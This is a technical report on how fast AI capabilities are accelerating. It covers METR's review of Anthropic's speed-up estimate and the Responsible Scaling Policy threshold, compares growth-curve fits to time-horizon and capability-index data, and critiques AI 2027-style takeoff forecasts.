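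Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

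Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR based its conclusions partly on the redacted evidence. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are therefore not a reason to raise the estimate, and how much weight to give METR's judgement depends on how much one trusts METR.

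METR's starting expectations make its conclusion somewhat more persuasive. Its staff considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growing amounts of computing power. After seeing the internal data, most of the people who worked on the study accepted a doubling as the most likely estimate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

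The ratio of 1.9 measures only how scores changed. METR based its view of the cause on other evidence, including interviews, staff surveys, and data on computing power and headcount, and that view is much less certain.

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train models. If compute grows at the same rate as before, it can explain why scores keep rising, but not why they rise faster.

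This leaves several possible causes, such as better ideas, more researchers, better data and help from AI. In its April system card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said that AI models had not helped them significantly. METR also concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

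By October 2026, METR thought that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, though Infobae notes that this estimate was highly uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own. The cause of the speed-up therefore seems to have changed during the period that the ratio averages over. Even if the 80% is right for October 2026, AI may not have caused 80% of the difference between the growth rates before and after October 2025.

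Estimates of individual productivity are hard to convert into estimates of overall progress. In an informal Slack poll about Mythos Preview, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much more productive AI made them, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that a gain of this size would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold speed-up would already multiply overall progress by about 1.75.

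A simple model shows how far apart these views are. Let u be the productivity gain and suppose that

progress multiplier = u^ε,

where ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. If a doubling takes a 40-fold gain, ε is ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19. If a fourfold gain gives 1.75, ε is ln 1.75 / ln 4 ≈ 0.40. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12-fold, as The Indian Express notes, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The table applies both elasticities to these answers.

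| Model in the survey | Reported productivity gain | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.19 | Progress multiplier, ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The October estimates fall on either side of a doubling, so the surveys are consistent with METR's view but also with a considerably smaller or larger effect. The reported gains may also be very inaccurate. METR treated the Slack answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and individual gains do not translate directly into company-wide progress. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already recommended larger surveys with different wording and finer answer options.

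### A threshold at a factor of two

The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has attached a threshold to it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, refers to a "dramatic acceleration", meaning a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of progress. A ratio of 2 on the AECI would meet this threshold only if the faster pace lasted and AI was responsible for it.

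In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the true value might plausibly be above 2.

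METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", since the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's broader conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration at the time.

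In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

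The published numbers are not enough to tell whether she is right. If METR's interval is treated as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. But if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a ratio of 2 means that AI alone increased the pace by a factor of only 1.8. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the ratio would have to be at least 2.25, which has about a 20% chance under the same distribution.

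That calculation is probably too strict, since it uses the average growth rate since October 2025 and progress may have been faster by the end of the period. It also treats the 80% AI share as exact. A share of 90% would lower the required ratio to 2.1, and a share of 60% would raise it to 2.7. Whether the same growth in scores meets the threshold could therefore depend on the estimated AI share, which is based mainly on interviews, surveys and redacted data.

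If progress in the years before October 2025 was unusually slow, Anthropic could cross the threshold without having more than doubled a normal rate of progress. A policy that depends on a ratio needs to fix the baseline period. Otherwise, changing the fitting window can move the company above or below the threshold. In his 5 November statement, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress, including where the company stands against its policy.

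## Whether the data can tell one growth curve from another

A forecaster cannot tell from a speed-up ratio whether growth has settled at a higher constant rate, is still accelerating or is about to level off. The curves for these three cases can stay close together for years before they separate. Analysts who tried to pick the best curve in 2025 and 2026 chose ones ranging from an S-curve that was already flattening to a hyperbola that would become infinite within months.

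### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI made the broadest comparison in its April 2026 study. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first data point.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
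|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for all others | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one breakpoint | changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises ever faster |
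| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

The time horizons are in logarithms, so the exponential in this table means double-exponential growth in minutes. Epoch AI constrained the coefficients of the last five curves so that they can only bend upwards, and the list includes no S-curve. The study therefore tests for acceleration and could easily miss a trend that was starting to flatten.

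Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version keeps only models that set a record, and another keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two give the frontier a value for every day, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

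Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window validation, so that the more flexible curves had no automatic advantage. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, such as January 2024 for time horizons or June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far the predictions missed the later scores. It then added one data point at a time until the end of the record, refitting every curve and measuring the misses again at each step. The winner was the curve with the lowest average error on scores from the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI also calculated errors for the next data point and for 3, 9 and 12 months, but it chose six months as the main test in advance, so it could not pick the range that gave the most striking result.

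Seven models from METR's January suite are enough to illustrate the procedure. The first window contains both versions of GPT-4, along with GPT-4o (which has a time horizon of about 5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the typical error, in doublings, for a straight line and a quadratic.

| Last model in the window | Models predicted | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 and GPT-5 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
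| o3 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 1.30 |

The quadratic does better at first because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far above the three older models, and a straight line can't follow such a bend. After that, the quadratic overshoots. When fitted to the data up to GPT-5, it predicts a horizon of 19 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and the line predicts 4.4 hours. The actual score was 5.3 hours.

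Removing GPT-5 reverses this ranking. The only prediction left within six months of a cutoff is the one for o3, which the quadratic misses by 0.2 doublings and the line by 1.6. Epoch AI checked its own rankings similarly, leaving out each data point in turn or, in the daily versions, each block of 10% of the days. It counted a curve among the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer models, a curve can qualify by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate rather than as a formal test.

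### What the forecasting test found

Epoch AI found acceleration on the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures, but on each measure alone several accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

The three measures do not confirm the result independently, because they test many of the same models over the same months and concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Expanding-window validation fits each curve without the later scores, but whoever chooses the curves to compare can see those scores. In June 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, nobody could have proposed a separate line for reasoning models.

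WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have recently trained for. But the record contains only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. A straight line can give the best forecasts over so short a period even if progress is accelerating, so this result is weak evidence against a speed-up.

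### Four trends through the same task results

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss used a Bayesian model to estimate the horizons and their trend together. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and uses the data to narrow it (the posterior). Moss assumed that each AI model's ability depends on its release date, and that each task's difficulty rises with the time people need to complete it but also varies between tasks of the same length.

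Moss fitted four trends to ability: a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and he concluded that they fit equally well. The four trends give different forecasts, and the table shows when each reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

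| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The choice between the straight line and the quadratic moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The S-curve changes the answer completely, and the task results contain no clear evidence against it.

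Moss initially used only the models in METR's newer suite. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full range best. When Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data, the gap between their scores shrank to about 3 points. The added models also created a visible kink in the data that no single smooth trend fits well. Moss did not fit a piecewise line, the kind of curve that did best in Epoch AI's comparison.

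They also disagreed about the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. It can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. Moss first wrote that METR's figures were about ten times too high for random tasks. METR staff replied that their method was closer to the random-task version than he had assumed, and he accepted that he had described it wrongly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

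A disagreement about level shifts forecast dates less if growth is accelerating. In Moss's results, switching from an average task to a random one delays the one-month date at 80% success by 20 months under the straight-line fit, from February 2029 to October 2030, but by only 11 months under the quadratic fit.

### A past speed-up and a continuing one

Epoch AI's evidence for acceleration is compatible with Moss's failure to distinguish between curves. To show that progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023, an analyst needs two average rates that differ by more than their errors. To show that progress was still accelerating in 2025, the analyst must detect a change of rate within the recent data, which cover a shorter period and so give a far less precise estimate. Moss's main dataset also starts around the time of the kink, so most of it comes from after the speed-up.

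Epoch AI's two-segment fit to the ECI is hard to distinguish from a quadratic, even though the fit has no acceleration after its break in April 2024 and the quadratic keeps accelerating. Over the four years of data, the closest quadratic is typically only 0.6 points from the two-segment fit, less than the scatter of the scores around either curve. In December 2025 the quadratic is growing by 17.6 points a year, compared with 15.5 for the second segment, and its growth rate rises by 3.2 points a year every year. The curves are therefore 3.9 points apart one year after the data end and 10.8 points apart after two.

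The first new data did not separate the two-segment curve from the quadratic. From 11 December 2025 to 3 September 2026, the two-segment curve predicts a gain of 11.3 points and the quadratic a gain of 13.6. The ECI record rose by 12.3 points, roughly midway between the two predictions.

The newest time-horizon scores also depend on modelling choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried about a dozen reasonable ways to turn Claude Opus 4.6's task results into a 50% horizon, and the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. METR suspects that the drop reflects noise from having few tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

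The choice of horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 can reverse the sign of the acceleration. The quadratic through six record models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, gave an acceleration of +0.2 doublings per year per year. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes and the other five stay the same, it becomes −4.0.

Longer tasks will reduce this noise, but they could also introduce bends in the curve. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to keep the roughly steady relationship between human time and difficulty that holds for most of the current suite. If 30-hour and 100-hour tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would let a model complete tasks across that whole range, and its horizon would appear to rise sharply. If difficulty rose unusually steeply there, the horizon would seem to level off.

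They also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, and after rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's horizons. The speed-up in METR's series is therefore probably not an artifact of the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

### A hyperbola and its correction

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a LessWrong user called Valentin2026 argued in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* that horizons were growing faster than exponentially. The post borrowed a formula from the physics of phase transitions,

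H = A / (t₁ − t)^q,

where H is the horizon, t₁ is the date at which it becomes infinite (the singularity), and q sets the shape of the approach. On this curve the growth rate of the logarithm is q/(t₁ − t), so the doubling time is (t₁ − t) × ln 2 / q and shrinks in a straight line to zero. By singularity the post meant only that AI could do software tasks of any length.

| q | Fitted date of the singularity |
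|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The data did not determine the choice among these dates. Valentin2026 found that the fit kept improving as q increased, but stopped at q = 3 because exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and because a singularity ought to follow soon after models can do a month of work. The first date proved wrong 18 days later, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon of about five hours.

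The fit improved as q increased, which was a warning sign. If q and the distance to the singularity grow together, the hyperbola turns into an ordinary exponential. A fit that keeps improving in that direction suggests that an exponential would fit even better.

The exponential fitted better than the hyperbola once both were fitted in the same way. Another user, gjm, read the code and noticed that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors in raw values. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than ...*, gjm reports that the exponential's total error falls from 1.29 to 0.107 when it too is fitted to raw values, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. An earlier comment by gjm gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still worse than the exponential's. The hyperbola also fitted worse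 when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. Valentin2026 checked the correction, agreed with it and added a notice to the top of the original post.

The scale has such a large effect because squaring raw errors gives the largest horizons most of the weight. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for both the first GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes. The raw errors are 0.7 and 64 minutes, so Claude Opus 4.5 counts about 8,400 times as much in the sum of squares. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. The last year or so of data therefore determines nearly all of a fit to raw values, even if the fit starts in 2019.

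The correction does not rule out a singularity. Moss also tried a curve with one, and his posterior for its date was hardly different from his prior, because a distant singularity changes the doubling time too slowly to detect. If the singularity is ten years away, a doubling time of 4.3 months shrinks by only about 13 days in the next year, which keeps it within Moss's 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for a straight trend. Data like these can exclude a singularity in the next few months but provide almost no evidence about one in the 2030s.

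Whether horizons grow hyperbolically may also depend on how they are defined. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a 2026 post that also uses the AIC, argues that METR's measure probably grows exponentially but that a horizon defined relative to human performance probably grows hyperbolically. METR uses the same success rate at every task length, although people also fail more often at long tasks. If the horizon is instead the task length at which AI falls behind people, it would become infinite as soon as a model matched them at every length, even if the model's abilities were improving steadily.

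### S-curves through the same scores

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 15 of METR's record models. They fitted an S-curve,

H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, the date after which the horizon gains fewer minutes per day. They put that date at 6 June 2025. According to them, METR had also fitted an S-curve to its earlier data, and its inflection point was far in the future.

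Ge and colleagues' S-curve misses the 15 horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same flaw as the one in the hyperbolic post: the S-curve was fitted to raw minutes and METR's exponential to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the S-curve has more parameters and that they tested it only on the data they had fitted. They present it as a plausible alternative to the exponential rather than a refutation.

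A single S-curve is also hard to reconcile with the older models. On a logarithmic scale, its growth rate falls from the start and is half the original rate by the inflection point. METR's doubling times became shorter after 2023, which this curve can't reproduce. This mismatch barely affects the error in a fit to raw values, because models with horizons of a few minutes contribute very little to it.

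The forecast failed almost immediately. On METR's older suite, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 138 in August, so an S-curve that passes close to both is at about 115 minutes at its inflection point in early June. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling is somewhere under four hours. The last model in the data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 289 minutes on the same suite, which is over the ceiling. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, even the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling.

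Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies one S-curve for the abilities of base models by another for reasoning. In this model, a new technology can keep total growth close to exponential while an older one levels off. They proved that a product of such curves keeps rising until its last inflection point and then flattens. Fitted to METR's results, the model puts the base curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then starts to level off, unless there is another breakthrough.

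In both this account and Epoch AI's best curve, the recent growth comes from reasoning models. They differ on how long those models can keep improving, which the models' scores so far do not determine. The public ECI showed no plateau by autumn 2026. *Position* (2026), a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the S-curve argument and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

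The failure of one S-curve is little evidence against S-curves with higher ceilings. Far below its ceiling K, an S-curve is nearly identical to the exponential Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Its value H falls short of that exponential by exactly the fraction H/K, so a model at 10% of the ceiling is 10%, or 0.15 doublings, below the exponential. At the inflection point the gap is one doubling, about the size of METR's usual error in each direction. If the exponential doubles every four months, the curve takes about 13 months to go from 10% of the ceiling to the inflection point. Growth could therefore be little more than a year from slowing to half its original rate, with almost no sign of a ceiling in the data.

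When no ceiling is visible, a forecaster has to rely on knowledge of what drives progress or on a general rule about how long trends last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the S-curve paper as its main example of declaring an inflection point too early, along with repeated forecasts that solar power's growth was about to level off. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, it recommends assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

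However, the rule needs a starting date, so it has the same problem it is meant to avoid. The formula behind the 22% is x/(a + x), where a is the age of the trend and x is the number of years ahead. If the current trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when the essay appeared in May 2026, and the formula gives about a 55% chance that it ends within two years.

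## How a fitted curve becomes a takeoff date

To turn a fitted curve into a takeoff date, a forecaster needs four numbers: how capable the best models are now, how fast they are improving, how quickly that rate is changing, and how capable an AI must be to automate AI research. The first three usually come from a fit, so they depend on its window. The fourth is a judgement, because no AI has reached that level.

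### At a constant doubling time

If the time horizon doubles every D days, rising from H₀ to a target H₁ takes

D × log₂(H₁/H₀) days.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A common target is a working month of 167 hours, which is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away. The table applies METR's doubling times for three starting dates to that gap.

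| Fit starts in | Doubling time, days | Days to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 747 | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 497 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 337 | January 2027 |

The estimate of the current time horizon now affects the forecast date about as much as the doubling time does. At 130.8 days per doubling, a one-month horizon is 662 days away if Claude Opus 4.6 is at the lower end of METR's interval (5 hours) and 175 days away if it is at the upper end (66 hours). That range is wider than the table's. When Kwa and colleagues made their forecast in 2025, eight doublings remained, so an error of one doubling in the current horizon mattered much less.

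The two errors also reinforce each other, because the newest score sets the starting level and has the most influence on the recent slope. With Claude Mythos Preview at the low end of its interval, 8.5 hours, the line through the recent record models had a doubling time of 129 days and reached a one-month horizon in 554 days. With it at the high end, 55 hours, the doubling time was 88 days and the line reached that horizon in 141 days. If the doubling time stayed at 111 days in both cases, the estimates would be 477 and 178 days.

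The target horizon is harder to define because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa writes that a three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can replace a worker who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

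Real research is also messier than the test tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their longer tasks on a scale up to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, but writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model could therefore reach a one-month horizon on tidy tasks without being able to do a month of research.

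Forecasters have chosen very different targets. Of two who worked on the same model in 2025, one set the target at six weeks of work and the other at ten years. The longer target is 80 times the shorter, or 6.3 more doublings. At 130.8 days per doubling, that makes the forecast date 2.3 years later.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Growth is superexponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed share q less time than the one before. If the first takes D, the next takes D(1 − q), the one after that D(1 − q)², and n doublings take

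D × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / q.

As n grows, (1 − q)ⁿ approaches zero and the total time approaches D/q. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of 130.8 days.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Days to one month of work | Years to ten years of work | Years to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
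| 0% | 497 | 3.8 | never |
| 5% | 463 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 431 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 402 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The choice of q moves the date for the one-month target by only about three months, but it moves the dates for longer horizons far more. The choice of q alone also determines whether there is a date for an infinite horizon.

The date also depends on D. If q is 10%, an infinite horizon is 5.4 years away with METR's doubling time since 2019 and 2.4 years away with its doubling time since 2024. A temporary burst of progress would bring the date forward in two ways, by shortening D and by looking like evidence for a positive q.

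Estimating q from the scores is nearly impossible at present. In this model the doubling time falls by q days per day, so a q of 10% shortens it by 36.5 days in a year. In a quadratic fit, q values of 5%, 10% and 15% correspond to initial accelerations of about 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 doublings per year per year. But the uncertainty in Claude Mythos Preview's score alone made the acceleration estimated from METR's recent record models range from −2.7 to +7.8.

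### The curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use such a curve is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company and superintelligence follows within the same year. A separate model estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply.

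One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting at 15 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave superexponential growth a weight of 45%. In that case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 4.5/0.10 = 45 months. The simulation also sped up research as AI improved, so growth was superexponential in calendar time even in the runs that started from an exponential.

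A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on D and q, so an AI limited to a nanosecond of work today would reach it on the same day as one that could do 15 minutes. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

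*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the current horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If today's horizon were half as long and q were 10%, the first doubling would take 145 days instead of 131, and every later date would come 145 days later. This is sensible behavior, but it requires D and H₀ to come from the same moment in the trend. They don't if a forecaster combines the newest horizon with an average doubling time from a long window.

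titotal also fitted two curves with three coefficients each to METR's data, which then contained 11 models. They were almost indistinguishable over those models. One had doublings that shrank by 8.4% each time and reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months by then. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

A chart on the AI 2027 website left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models in METR's series. The AI Futures Project told titotal that these models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal objected that the chart included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was also only seconds long, and that adding the missing models made the curve fit worse. A later version of the chart included them. In their reply, the forecasters still gave models before GPT-3.5 less weight because METR had measured them on a qualitatively different set of tasks.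 That is a fair reason to distrust the oldest scores, but without them there is little evidence on whether the doubling time has been shrinking since the start of the series.

The chart's caption also gave the reduction per doubling as 15%, whereas the model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that difference alone would shorten the time to an infinite horizon from 45 months to 30. The chart did not come from the model, and Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough idea of the model.

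A more complicated version of the model started from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to AI scores and assumed a ceiling of 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human performance. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the latest scores were already close to the fitted ceiling. The simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of when AI would reach 1.5 instead of the S-curve's dates, though Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates.

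### Why growth might be superexponential

The forecasters rely more on conceptual arguments than on the recent speed-up, which they agree is weak evidence. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), growth has to become superexponential at some point.

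They also argue that long tasks depend on a small set of shared skills, such as planning, dividing work into parts and noticing mistakes, while very short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. Improving a shared skill helps with many tasks, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less additional compute than going from one minute to two.

titotal doubts that this applies to current AI. Models learn from examples, and far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. A beginner can do some week-long jobs by following tutorials, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience.

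Shrinking delays between training a model and releasing it bring release dates closer together, which makes recent progress look faster than it was. The forecasters had also cited these shorter delays as evidence for a superexponential trend, when they are a reason to doubt one. Lifland agreed to remove the argument after titotal pointed this out.

The argument from infinite horizons is sounder, but it applies to the end of the trend and does not show when the curve starts to bend. The horizon might also stay finite under METR's definition, which does not compare an AI's success rate with people's. Lifland suspects that doublings become substantially easier only once horizons reach weeks or months. If he is right, most of the data so far come from before the bend, and fitting q to them would give the wrong answer. He concluded that a constant q bends the curve too early, but found no better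 formula that was as simple.

In the reply, he nevertheless chose 8% as his median for q in the next model, down from 10% in AI 2027. With D at 130.8 days, that change would move the infinite horizon from 3.6 to 4.5 years away. The new model counts doublings against effective compute rather than time, so its dates do not follow directly from this formula. Kwa regards the parameter as the model's weak point. He writes in METR's note that changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to determine it.

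The critique led to corrections. titotal ran the model backwards and found that its factor for how much AI speeds up research fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. This was caused by a bug that, halfway to a superhuman coder, made AI multiply the pace of research by 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. With all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

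### How the AI Futures forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The table gives each forecaster's median date.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
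|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons why the medians moved about a year and a half closer in April. METR's new test suite and several new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. With a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's change cuts the time to any target by 27%. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

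One strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, thus affected the level, the growth rate and the target. This is reasonable if the model really showed that less capability is enough. But if its score was partly luck, all three revisions share the same error, and the forecast is less certain than it would be if each revision rested on separate evidence.

By August, the group had added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with a simple version of the uplift method, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

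Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled every two months. But the last survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's earlier trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months as a compromise, partly out of deference to colleagues. His Automated Coder would arrive around May 2027 with a doubling time of two months, or around November 2027 with 3.5 months.

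The first survey also matters because the calculation subtracts one, so a small difference in a low early answer has a large effect. If staff had reported 1.5 at the start instead of 1.25, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months rather than two.

Even in August, the uncertainty was large. Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. The three methods gave similar central dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

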